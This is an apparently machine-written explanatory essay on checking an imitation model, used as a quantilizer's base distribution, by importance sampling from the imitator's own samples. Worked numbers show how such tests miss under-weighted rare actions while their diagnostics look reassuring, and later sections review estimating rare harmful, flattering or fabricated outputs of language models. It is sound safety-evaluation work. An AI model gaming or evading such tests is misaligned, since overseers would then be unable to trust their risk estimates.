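# Testing an imitator with its own samples: the circularity of using it as the importance-sampling proposal

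## What is being checked, and why draw the test actions from the imitator?

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that picks at random from the better actions a person might take, instead of searching for the single best action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2015. The agent needs a probability distribution over human actions to pick from. Nobody can write one down, so a designer would probably use an imitator, a machine-learning model trained to predict what people do. Any such model will be wrong somewhere. Its errors about rare and highly useful actions matter more than most, because those are the actions a quantilizer selects.

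Checking an imitator against people takes human time, and rare actions take the most. To save time, a tester can draw actions from the imitator itself, or from a version of it tilted toward useful actions, ask people about those, and use importance sampling to correct for the skewed draw. The design looks circular, since an imitator that wrongly assigns an action a near-zero probability will seldom produce it for inspection. No published study seems to treat this exact design. Statisticians have worked out how importance sampling fails, and machine-learning researchers have studied how imitators go wrong, but few papers combine the two.

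### The quantilizer and its base distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as selecting a random action from the top n% of some distribution, sorted by expected utility. The distribution is the quantilizer's base distribution, and n% is the top fraction t. Utility is the score the designers have given the agent to pursue, and it may leave out things they care about.

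Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the exact form. The agent ranks all actions by utility and cuts the list where the total base probability, counted from the top, reaches t. Each action above the cut gets its base probability divided by t, the action at the cut gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. For example, suppose four actions have base probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, from least to most useful, and t is 0.05. The most useful action gets 0.02/0.05, or 0.40, the next gets the remaining 0.60, and the other two get zero. When t is 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As t shrinks toward zero, the agent comes to choose the best action that has any base probability.

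The rule only divides by t, so no action becomes more than 1/t times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Taylor used this cap to derive a limit on the expected cost of using the agent. The cap is useful only if the base distribution is itself fairly safe. MIRI suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. *When to use quantilization* justifies trusting people in this role on the grounds that a teacher may forget to include some possible failure in the utility function, but should not leave out the mistakes he often makes himself. The quantilizer should sample from this human distribution h, where h(a) is the probability that the chosen people take action a in a given situation.

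### An imitator in place of people

People can provide samples from h, but not h itself. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the natural workaround is to train a generative model on human actions, such as a language model that reads a description of a good person starting a task and continues with that person's plan. Drawing 1/t plans from the model (100 for t = 0.01) and returning the best one then gives a rough quantilizer with very little extra work. This quantilizer uses the model's distribution m in place of h, so the agent inherits any errors in m.

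Carey tried this on a small scale, using neural networks trained by behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's next move from the current state. The human data were 901 runs of a game about driving a car between two hills, 3,835 runs with a simulated hopping robot and 380 games of video pinball. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked the runs by score and cloned only the best fraction t. For the hopping robot, t = 0.01 leaves about 38 runs to learn from. Carey named two gaps between the theory and the experiment. The algorithms have only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer that the theorems describe. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, yet the quantilizers did somewhat worse there than plain imitation. The experiment does not show how much imitation errors contributed to this,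 because it does not separate them from other causes.

Researchers already doubted in 2016 that imitation would work for harder tasks. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed robust human imitation among eight open research problems. They asked how to train a system on a person's past answers with a statistical guarantee that it would eventually answer well. They were unsure that imitation could scale to work such as designing a new type of jet engine, where the system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer. Language models have since become far better at imitating human text, but fluency on common text doesn't guarantee that they imitate rare actions accurately. The rest of the construction isn't routine either. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the proponents of training AIs to be risk-averse called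 how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

An imitator can err in two directions. One is to under-weight an action, which means giving it much less probability than people do. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post about agents that lie between imitation and maximisation, gives an example. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot use the person's method. An imitator trained on the person's filled-in grids will then usually fail to complete the puzzle, so it under-weights the correct grid, which people often reach.

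The opposite error is an over-weighted action, which the imitator makes much more probable than people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about the demonstrator at once, cannot avoid such errors in unfamiliar situations. It must give real credence to many actions that the person would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. They add that training can usually be expected to shrink only one kind of discrepancy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from h to m, which is the average of log(h/m) over the actions people take. In their counterexample, a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a tiny probability. This divergence is then tiny too, but the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the imitator's actions, is infinite.

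### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In some situation, the rare and highly useful actions form a set R, made up of three groups, A, B and E. The groups are equally useful and differ only in how likely people and the imitator are to choose them. All actions outside R are ordinary. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each group as a single action.

| Actions | Human probability h | Imitator probability m | h/m | Expected number in 500 human actions |
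|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 500 | 2.5 |
| E | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| All of R | 0.00901 | 0.00501 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Everything else | 0.99099 | 0.99499 | 0.996 | 495.5 |

The imitator weights A correctly, but it underweights B by a factor of 500 and overweights E by a factor of 100. B makes up more than half of what people do within R.

An overall score for the imitator would barely reflect any of this. The average of log(h/m) over human actions, which Cohen and colleagues expect training to keep small, is about 0.027 with natural logarithms. The imitator therefore gives people's actual choices a probability that is, on a geometric average, 2.7 per cent too low. A developer who saw only that figure might well be satisfied, and would have to look at R in particular to find out about B.

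### What it costs to watch people

The simplest check is to put people in the situation repeatedly and count what they do. If people choose an action from some group with probability d, and the observations are independent, the chance that the group never appears in N observations is (1 − d)^N. With a budget of 500 human queries, all used this way, group A fails to appear with probability 0.996^500, about 13 per cent, and group B with probability 8 per cent. Group E fails to appear 99.5 per cent of the time, which is reasonable because people hardly ever choose those actions.

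Rearranged, the formula shows that a tester needs roughly 3/d observations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a group at least once, which is about 600 for B, 750 for A and 300,000 for E. Measuring an action's probability accurately takes many more observations than seeing it once. With 500 observations, the standard error on h(R) is about 0.0042, nearly half of the true value of 0.00901. The tester would need about 11,000 observations to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. These counts are for a single situation, and h may be quite different in the next.

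How serious this problem is depends on the task. Carey and a student volunteer produced the runs for the hopping robot in around four hours, but getting 11,000 jet-engine designs from engineers would be much harder.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a quantity under one distribution while drawing samples from another. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the purpose as making samples more likely to come from the regions that matter most. Here those regions are R, and the quantity is

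h(R) = Σ h(a), summed over the actions a in R.

Now choose a second distribution q, the proposal, from which to draw the actions for checking. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(a) changes nothing:

h(R) = Σ q(a) · [h(a)/q(a)], summed over the actions a in R.

Read this way, h(R) is an average over draws from q, in which a draw counts for h(a)/q(a) if it lands in R and for zero if it does not. So the tester draws actions a₁, …, aₙ from q and computes

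estimate of h(R) = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ in R] · h(aᵢ)/q(aᵢ),

where 1[aᵢ in R] is 1 if the draw lies in R and 0 otherwise. The factor h(a)/q(a) is the importance weight. If q draws group A a hundred times as often as people choose it, each such draw counts for a hundredth.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals h(R), as long as the support condition holds. *Finite-sample Guarantees for Winsorized Importance Sampling* (Orenstein, 2018) requires the proposal to have positive probability wherever the quantity being averaged is not zero. Here, that means q must give some probability to every action in R that people ever take. *Importance Sampling* (Technion, 2016), a set of lecture notes, has a stricter version that covers every action with positive h, whether or not it is in R. If q gave B no probability, the estimate would settle on 0.00401,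 the human probability of A and E together, however many draws the tester made. The imitator in the example meets the condition because it gives B a probability of 0.00001.

According to the Technion notes, the best proposal is proportional to the size of the quantity times its probability under the target. For a set like R, this means q(a) = h(a)/h(R) inside R and zero outside, which is the human distribution restricted to R. In the example, that proposal would choose A 44 per cent of the time, B 55 per cent and E 0.1 per cent. Every draw would carry the same weight, 0.00901, so a single draw would give the exact answer with no variance. But writing down this proposal requires h(R), the number the tester is trying to estimate.

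When the proposal is not ideal, an unbiased estimate can be very inaccurate. Orenstein illustrates this with a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth worked on in 1976, counting the paths that lead from one corner of a 10 × 10 grid to the opposite corner without crossing themselves. Knuth built random paths step by step, avoiding any move that would leave the path trapped, and weighted each finished path by one over its probability. A few thousand paths gave an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁴, against a true count of about 1.56 × 10²⁴. Orenstein then let paths become trapped and counted those as zero. This proposal still meets the support condition and the estimator is still unbiased, but with a million paths the mean estimate was 2.14 × 10²⁴ with a standard deviation of 5.39 × 10²⁶, about 250 times the mean. The standard deviation was so large because most draws contributed little or nothing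 and the estimate depended on a few with enormous weights.

Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. With a finite list of actions and the support condition met, the variance must be finite, but it can still be too large for a tester with 500 queries to get a usable estimate. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the proposal puts probability on every action that matters under h. Statisticians sometimes guard against poor coverage with a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the samples from a second, broader distribution.

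### Why the imitator is the obvious proposal

The ideal proposal is h restricted to R. Nobody has h, but the developer has m, which was built only to resemble h. Most people would first try substituting m for h in the formula, and this would give exactly the ideal proposal if the imitator were perfect.

The imitator is also a practical source of test actions. The importance weights have q(a) in the denominator, so the tester needs a proposal whose probabilities can be computed. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* requires the same of the distributions it compares, and suggests variational autoencoders (neural networks that generate data from a compressed code) as models that meet this requirement. Language models also meet it, because they assign a probability to each successive piece of text. Drawing from such a model costs very little compared with an hour of an expert's time.

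Plain m has an obvious drawback, though. Only 0.5 per cent of its draws fall in R, or about 2.5 out of 500, which is fewer than people themselves would supply. The remedy is to tilt the imitator toward useful actions:

q(a) proportional to m(a) · exp(βU(a)),

where U(a) is the utility of the action and β sets the strength of the tilt. With β = 0 this is m again. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is 1 inside R and 0 outside. A β of about 5.3 multiplies the odds of landing in R by nearly 200, and then half the draws do so, about 250 of the 500. As β grows without limit the proposal becomes m restricted to R, with no queries spent on ordinary actions. The same result is available by brute force: a computer draws from m some 100,000 times, throws away everything outside R and passes the remaining 500 or so to people.

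Exponential tilting is a textbook method, and Ulm University's *Methods of Monte Carlo Simulation* covers it right after the ideal, zero-variance proposal. Developers of language models also routinely produce tilted imitators. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes tuning a model on human preferences, when the reward is accurate, as a tilt by exp(Q/λ), where Q is how acceptable an output really is. This is the same formula with 1/λ in place of β. When the reward is inaccurate, the paper adds a second tilt toward whatever spurious features the reward has picked up. A developer who uses a preference-tuned model as the proposal may therefore be tilting toward something other than U.

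### When the target is people

In Knuth's problem, the numerator of every weight was easy to compute, because a program can quickly check whether a path has reached the far corner without crossing itself. Importance sampling usually works this way. The target distribution is hard to sample from, but a computer can evaluate it at any given point, at least up to a constant.

Here the difficulty is reversed. The tester can sample from h by recording what people do, though this is expensive, but no computer can evaluate h(a) for any action. The tester can also show people an action that the model proposed and ask about it. But even an honest person who looks at an action from group B does not know that h(a) is 0.005. They may be able to tell that the plan is sensible, or that they might have thought of it themselves, but neither judgement gives the tester a probability.

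Suppose for now that this problem does not exist and that asking about an action reveals h(a) exactly. This assumption favors the design. Someone who watches 500 free human choices gets 500 yes-or-no observations of R, which give only rough counts even for the common groups. Someone who asks about 500 proposed actions gets the exact probability of each, and a single query about B would reveal the imitator's 500-fold error. With exact answers, the test can miss an error only if it never asks about the action concerned, and the proposal alone determines which actions it asks about.

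## Which errors does such a proposal find, and which does it miss?

A tester can catch an error only in actions that people check. If the tester draws n actions independently from a proposal q, the chance that none of them belongs to a group G is (1 − q(G))^n. This is the same formula as for watching people, with the proposal's probability in place of the human one. For a tester who draws from the untilted imitator, q is m.

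In the worked example, 500 draws from the imitator miss the under-weighted group B in 99.5 per cent of runs and the over-weighted group E in 61 per cent. With 500 observed human choices instead, the miss rates are 8 per cent for B and 99.5 per cent for E.

If the imitator gives a group k times the probability that people do, whether k is above or below 1, the group turns up k times as often in the test as it would among the same number of human choices. Large under-weighting errors are therefore harder to find than small ones. If the human probability of B is 0.005, 500 draws miss B in 61 per cent of runs when the imitator under-weights it fivefold, 95 per cent when it does so fiftyfold, and 99.5 per cent when it does so five-hundredfold. Over-weighting errors become easier to find as they grow. If the human probability of E is 0.00001, 500 draws miss E in 95 per cent of runs when the imitator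 over-weights it tenfold, 61 per cent when it does so a hundredfold, and under 1 per cent when it does so a thousandfold.

Finding over-weighted actions is useful. Cohen and colleagues worried mainly about actions that an imitator might take and a person never would, and sampling from the imitator is a good way to look for those. These samples also complement training, where the usual loss averages over what people do. B contributes about 0.031 to that average, which totals only 0.027 because other terms are negative. In the divergence from m to h, which averages over what the imitator does, B contributes about −0.00006 and E contributes 0.0046. A developer who checks the imitator's own samples is measuring something close to this second average, so B hardly affects the result.

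Human samples have an advantage here because the tester can compute m(a) for any action a person takes, but cannot compute h(a) for an action the imitator proposes. If the imitator were right about B, there would be only a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing even one choice from B among 500 human ones, so two or three would be strong evidence of under-weighting. The tester does need some way to recognise those choices as one group, because a single detailed plan has a tiny probability under any model, and that alone is not evidence of an error.

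### What tilting changes

Tilting sends many more draws into R, but it does not correct the imitator's errors about which of the equally useful actions there are likely. To see this, take two actions a and b and divide their probabilities under the tilted proposal:

q(a)/q(b) = [m(a)/m(b)] · exp(β(U(a) − U(b))).

The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels. If a and b have the same utility, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio is m(a)/m(b), whatever the value of β. In the example, the imitator and every tilted version of it make A 400 times as likely as B, although people choose B slightly more often.

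Reinforcement learning does not avoid this problem, because in theory it also produces an exponential tilt of the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this for a standard objective that rewards good outputs and penalises divergence from the original model. At the optimum, two outputs with equal reward have the same probability ratio as in the original model. Real training may stop short of the optimum or distort these ratios, but the objective does not push them toward the human ratios.

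If the tilt puts half of the proposal's probability in R, each group in R becomes about 100 times as likely as it was under m. In 500 draws, the tester can expect about 200 from A, 50 from E and 0.5 from B. The over-weighted group E is practically certain to appear, but the draws miss B in 61 per cent of runs. Raising β until every draw lands in R doubles these expected counts, but the draws still miss B in 37 per cent of runs. A plain sample of 500 human choices, most of them ordinary, misses B in 8 per cent of runs.

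Tilting is sometimes better than watching people, though. At the strongest tilt, a group G in R has probability m(G)/m(R), which exceeds h(G) whenever the imitator under-weights G by a factor smaller than 1/m(R). In the example this limit is about 200, so an action in R that the imitator under-weights twentyfold would appear ten times as often in the tilted draws as in human choices. B is under-weighted by a factor of 500, which is over the limit, so it appears less often in the tilted draws than in human choices. If the imitator gave R a total probability of one in a million, the limit would be a million, and a 500-fold error would be easy to find. Tilting helps most when useful actions are very rare under the imitator and it under-weights them by a factor much smaller than 1/m(R).

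*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem for rare events in general. In sequences of problems where the proposal's probability for an event becomes negligible compared with the target's, plain sampling can succeed where importance sampling fails. The proof chooses a sample size between one over the target's probability and one over the proposal's. For B, with half of the draws in R, those two numbers are 200 and about 1,000. A budget of 500 lies between them, so the tester is likely to see B in samples from people but not likely to see it in samples from the tilted imitator.

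When utilities differ, the exponential can reduce the imitator's neglect of B or worsen it. Offsetting a 500-fold error takes β(U(B) − U(A)) of about 6.2. At the β of 5.3 that puts half of the draws in R, B's utility would have to exceed A's by about 1.2, which is more than the gap between A and an ordinary action. If B's utility were instead 0.1 lower than A's, the exponential would make B a further 1.7 times rarer relative to A.

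### How wrong the estimate becomes

A tester may care less about whether B appears than about the estimate of h(R). The estimate's variance has a simple formula, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give in a more general form. Here it is

variance = (1/n) · [Σ h(a)²/q(a) − h(R)²], summed over the actions a in R.

Each term in the sum is h(a) multiplied by the importance weight h(a)/q(a). Under-weighting an action by a factor of k multiplies its term by k, and over-weighting it by the same factor divides the term by k. With half of the draws in R, the sum is 0.02509, of which B accounts for 0.02505 and E for about a billionth. B therefore accounts for nearly all of the variance, although it can expect only half a query. The 50 queries that go to E take up human time but barely affect the estimate.

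The tilted design has a standard error of 0.0071, against a true h(R) of 0.00901. Observing 500 human choices gives a smaller standard error, 0.0042, even though each observation is only a yes or no and the tilted design gets exact probabilities.

The standard error also makes the estimate look better behaved than it is. Any draw from A has a weight of about 0.01 and any draw from B a weight of about 5. If no draw comes from B, which happens in 61 per cent of runs, the estimate is close to 0.0040. If one does, in 30 per cent of runs, the estimate jumps to about 0.014. Two such draws bring it to about 0.024. These values average out to 0.00901, as they must for an unbiased estimator, but no single run of 500 gives an answer near 0.009. (With only three actions in R, a tester could skip the weights and add up the exact answers. The weights are for the realistic case, where each group stands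 for a great many actions with similar ratios.)

How many draws would be enough? Chatterjee and Diaconis looked for a better answer than the variance gives, because the variance often demands far more samples than good performance needs. For a rare set such as R, their answer depends on

L = Σ h_R(a) · log[h_R(a)/q(a)], where h_R(a) = h(a)/h(R).

Let L be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal, h restricted to R, to the proposal in use. The required sample size is roughly exp(L), provided that the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal proposal's density to the actual one's does not vary much around its average under the ideal proposal, which is L. With many more draws than exp(L), the estimate is close to the true value in percentage terms, but with many fewer it is probably too low. A proposal that neglects part of R therefore usually leads the tester to conclude that people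 take useful actions less often than they do.

Chatterjee and Diaconis note that the logarithm is often nearly constant in large systems, but in the example it is about 0.1 for A and 6.3 for B. With half of the draws in R, L is 3.55 and exp(L) is only 35, which would be badly misleading as a sample size. Their full theorem corrects for this variation, but at 500 draws the corrected bound on the average error exceeds 100 per cent and so gives no useful guarantee.

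Beh and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition. As a sequence of problems becomes harder, the estimate's percentage error goes to zero if and only if the ratio h_R(a)/q(a), divided by n, goes to zero for almost everything people do inside R. The proof concerns limits, but it suggests that in practice n should be many times the ratio for every group that makes up a substantial share of h(R). B makes up 55 per cent of h(R) and has a ratio of 556, so n should be many times 556.

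| Source of 500 actions | Chance of missing B | Standard error for h(R) = 0.00901 | exp(L) | Ratio h_R/q for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 0.0042 | 111 | 111 |
| Imitator, no tilt | 99.5% | 0.071 | 3,500 | 55,500 |
| Imitator, half of draws in R | 61% | 0.0071 | 35 | 556 |
| Imitator, all draws in R | 37% | 0.0050 | 17 | 278 |

Both tilted proposals look better than human choices when judged by exp(L) but worse when judged by the ratio for B, and the standard errors agree with the ratio for B. The average is low because the tilted imitator handles A so well. The tester would need about 1,800 human choices, or about 4,900 queries from the proposal that puts half its draws in R, to bring the standard error down to a quarter of h(R).

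The required sample size grows quickly when an action is a long plan. Chatterjee and Diaconis work out a case in which the target and the proposal are both binomial distributions, which count successes in N independent trials. Suppose that people take a certain kind of step with probability 0.9 at each point in a plan, and the imitator does so with probability 0.85. This error is small at any single step, but over 1,000 steps their formula gives a sample size of about 54,000 for estimating averages over human plans in general (a calculation from the variance gives about 270 million). Plans written by a language model can easily run to 1,000 words. The steps of a real plan are not independent, and many differences between plans do not matter to the tester, so the figure only roughly indicates how small errors accumulate.

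An estimate can be far off even when most draws land in the right set, as a simulation of automatic braking shows. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated the chance that a car fails to stop behind another because its obstacle detector repeatedly misses it. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crash. A simple hand-made proposal produced 77 crashes in 100 simulations and an estimated probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. A proposal trained to find the more probable crashes produced 52 in 100, but its estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 10³³ times higher. Both estimators have the same long-run average, so the hand-made proposal must have been finding extremely improbable crashes and missing the likelier ones, though a tester comparing only crash rates would have preferred it.

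### A tilt that follows one route

The trouble with B comes from an error in the imitator, but statisticians have known since the 1990s that tilting can also fail when the target distribution is known exactly. A common method was to use large deviations theory to find the most likely way for a rare event to happen, then tilt the proposal toward it. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which this method provably performs badly. In some, the variance falls more slowly than with naive sampling, or grows as the event becomes rarer. In others, the variance is infinite. In all of them, the event can happen in more than one way, and the tilt neglects the less likely ways.

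For example, suppose X follows the standard normal distribution and the rare event is that X is either at least 3 or at most −3.2. The upper part has probability 0.00135 and the lower part 0.00069, about a third of the total. Tilting by exp(3x) moves the centre of the distribution to 3, so half of all draws fall in the upper part but only about 3 in 10 billion fall in the lower part. A tester who makes 1,000 draws will nearly always get an estimate close to 0.00135, give or take 0.00008, although the true probability is 0.00204. The estimator is still unbiased, because a draw from the lower part would have a weight of more than a million. Its variance per draw is about 3,400, compared with 0.002 for plain sampling.

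A tilt by utility doesn't have to repeat this mistake. If the imitator is accurate and two routes to a useful result have equal utility, the tilted proposal keeps them in their human proportions, however large β is. But the mistake returns if one route scores even slightly lower. At β = 50, a utility difference of 0.1 cuts that route's frequency relative to the other by a factor of about 150, even with a perfect imitator. A designer who raises β to save human time can therefore lose whole kinds of plan.

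The problem can also return when the tester trains a separate model to produce high-scoring actions instead of reweighting the imitator exactly. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn that searches for failures in autonomous systems may settle on a single type, such as the most likely, the most extreme or the first one found. In their test problem, a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, an existing search method concentrated on one type of failure. Their method trains and combines several proposals so that different proposals can cover different types.

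Glasserman and Wang also found estimators that work for each of their examples, by giving explicit weight to the neglected paths. They could do so because they knew the target distribution and could work out every path to the event. Someone testing an imitator doesn't know all the paths. If the imitator gives B almost no probability, a second proposal trained from the same imitator probably won't find it either, unless something other than the imitator's probabilities guides the search toward B.

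### Why the method works for a model's own rare outputs

Recent good results from importance sampling on language models might seem to count against this pessimism. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a given question. Such answers can be very rare. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, chose the most likely next word at each step, its answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

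Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so they used a proposal, an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Their estimator is the one already given for h(R), but it replaces h with p, the original model's distribution over answers to one question, and R with the set of harmful answers. An automated judge decides whether each answer is harmful.

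They tested it on 313 harmful questions and five models of one to about 14 billion parameters. For each question they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two generally agreed. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also ran a smaller test on flattery and made-up facts, with 20 questions for each and two of the models. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct counts at every sample size, and their advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

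In their comparison, Angell and colleagues left out the questions for which 10,000 direct samples had found nothing harmful, which are the questions where a proposal could most easily miss something without anyone noticing. Some of their estimates are also far too small to check by direct sampling. One, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², and confirming it by counting would take hundreds of billions of answers. The evidence for the method is good for probabilities large enough to check by counting.

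None of this shows that an imitator agrees with people, because the target p is the language model's own distribution. We can compute p(x) for any answer, so every weight is known. The direct count used as a check comes from the same model. If that model rarely gives an answer that people often give, the estimate should be low, because users of the model will rarely see that answer.

Suppose we use the example's tilted proposal, with half its draws in R, to estimate m(R) instead of h(R). Every draw in R now has the same weight, about 0.01, including those from B and E. With 500 draws, the estimate is 0.0050 with a standard error of 0.0002, or about 4 per cent. This is an accurate estimate of how often the imitator takes rare, useful actions. People take them nearly twice as often, but the calculation can't show this because it includes no information about people.

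Other recent methods for language models also estimate probabilities under the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes most of them as building a proposal that favours the rare outputs and then correcting back to the original model's probabilities. Its own method draws only from the original model and spends more of the budget on unfinished outputs that look likely to lead to the rare event. This avoids some of the difficulty of designing a proposal, but it still estimates a probability under the model.

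The braking study of Innes and Ramamoorthy is closer to the problem of testing an imitator, because they did not sample the system they cared about, a detector that works on camera images of real traffic. Simulated images are a poor substitute for those, so they trained a small neural network to predict, from facts such as an obstacle's position and how much of it is hidden, whether the real detector would see it. The importance weights and the final estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ both use this network's probabilities. They acknowledge that the network cannot represent false alarms, and that its inputs leave out influences such as weather and time of day. If the real detector often fails in heavy rain, more simulations with the network will not reveal it, however good the proposal is.

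A tester working with people would make the same substitution if they used m(a) whenever h(a) was too hard to obtain. The weights would be easy to compute and the estimate would be stable, but it would estimate m(R).

### Actions that the utility function scores too low

So far the utility function has been right about which actions are useful. A tilted proposal also misses useful actions that the function scores too low, even if the imitator has their probabilities exactly right. Suppose that people choose a good plan with probability 0.005, the imitator agrees, and U scores the plan 0 instead of 1. Five hundred untilted draws miss the plan in 8 per cent of runs, the same rate as 500 observations of people. If half of the draws are in R, the tilt lowers the probability of everything scored 0, and the chance of a miss rises to 28 per cent. If all of them are in R, the plan cannot appear.

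The estimate of h(R) does not reveal this, because U also defines R. The tester gets the human probability of the actions that U scores highly, which do not include the plan. The test misses over-weighted actions with low scores for the same reason.

| Error | Draws from the imitator | Draws tilted toward high utility |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator over-weights a high-scoring action (E) | Appears more often than among people, but can still be too rare for the budget | Very likely to appear |
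| The imitator under-weights a high-scoring action by less than 1/m(R) | Appears less often than among people | Can appear more often than among people if the tilt is strong enough |
| The imitator under-weights a high-scoring action by more than 1/m(R) (B) | Almost never appears | Appears less often than among people at any tilt |
| The imitator gives zero probability to something people do | Never appears | Never appears |
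| The imitator over-weights a low-scoring action | Appears more often than among people | Becomes rarer as the tilt grows |
| The utility function scores a useful action too low | Appears as often as the imitator produces it | Becomes rarer as the tilt grows |

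## Can the test's own statistics reveal what it missed?

Someone who runs the tilted test does not know that group B exists. They can calculate the usual checks on an importance-sampling estimate from their 500 weights. In the worked example, with half of the draws in R, these checks look best in the 61 per cent of runs that miss B.

### Standard error, effective sample size and average weight

A run that misses B contains about 200 draws from A, 50 from E and 250 ordinary actions. The estimate of h(R) is about 0.0040, and the standard error calculated from the sample is 0.0002. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 0.0036 to 0.0044. The true value, 0.0090, is more than 20 standard errors above the estimate.

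The tester also gets the direction of the imitator's error wrong. The imitator gives R a probability of 0.0050, which understates how often people take rare, useful actions by 44 per cent. To the tester, it seems to overstate this by about a quarter, a gap of four or five standard errors. A developer who trusted the result might retrain the imitator to produce such actions even less often.

The standard error is so small because the tester calculates it from the sampled weights, which don't include B's large weight. If one draw comes from B, the calculated standard error rises to 0.010, above the true standard error of 0.0071. The nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only in the 39 per cent of runs that include a draw from B.

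Effective sample size fails similarly. This statistic, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 when one weight dominates. For the draws in R, it is about 200 when the run misses B and about 2 when the run includes one action from B. Testers usually distrust an estimate with a low effective sample size, so they would accept the run that missed B and reject the one that found it. If they calculate the statistic over all 500 draws instead, ordinary actions dominate both sums and the result is about 250 in either case.

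The average weight is too noisy to reveal that a run has missed B. Its expected value is Σ q(a) · h(a)/q(a) = Σ h(a) = 1, so an average below 1 could indicate that the proposal has left something out. But in a run that misses B, the average is typically about 0.996, with a standard error of 0.044. Most of that noise comes from chance variation in how many draws are ordinary actions.

If the proposal could never produce B, the average would settle at 0.995. The shortfall of 0.005 would reach two standard errors only after more than 155,000 queries. In that many queries, the actual proposal would draw B about 155 times.

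A tester can reduce the noise by fixing the number of ordinary draws in advance and using them to estimate the human probability outside R. How much this helps depends on how much h/m varies among ordinary actions. If its standard deviation is 0.1, detecting a shortfall of 0.005 takes about 1,600 queries, but if it is 0.5, detection takes about 40,000. The shortfall also would not show which actions were missing. All of this assumes that people can report h(a) exactly.

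The tester could also repeat the test and see whether the estimates agree. The chance that five runs would all miss B is only 8 per cent, so disagreement between them would probably expose the problem. But if the imitator under-weighted B by a factor of 5,000 instead of 500, all five would miss it 78 per cent of the time and agree closely on the wrong answer.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion events

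To judge how far to trust these checks in practice, we need cases where the right answer is known independently. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) constructs several hundred such cases. It estimates how often a language model's continuation of a fixed prompt contains some rare event. As in Angell and colleagues' work, the target is the model's own distribution, p.

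Their proposal q is a copy of the model trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The event is too rare to learn from directly, so they train q on a surrogate, a score that is informative even for outputs in which the event does not happen. If the event is that a certain token (a word or part of a word) appears, the surrogate is the log-probability q gives that token, averaged over all steps, and raising it makes the event more common.

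Training on the surrogate alone could concentrate q on a few easy ways of producing the event. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which they calculate at each step over the whole vocabulary. During training, the penalty automatically strengthens when the effective sample size is too small a fraction of the number of draws and weakens when the fraction is above its target. Training usually takes 300 steps of 128 outputs each, after which they fix the proposal and use it for ordinary importance sampling.

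They tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of the events, a chosen token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In another 63, a simple profanity classifier scores the output above some threshold. In the remaining ten, three chosen tokens all appear, either in a set order or in any order. The rarest events have probabilities of about one in a billion.

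Checking an estimate that small to 10 per cent precision by counting would take about 100 billion outputs. For single tokens, the researchers instead generated about a million ordinary outputs and, in each one, added up the probability the model gave the token at every step until it first appeared. Every output then contributes to the reference value, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest token events they report, the relative standard error was around 1 per cent.

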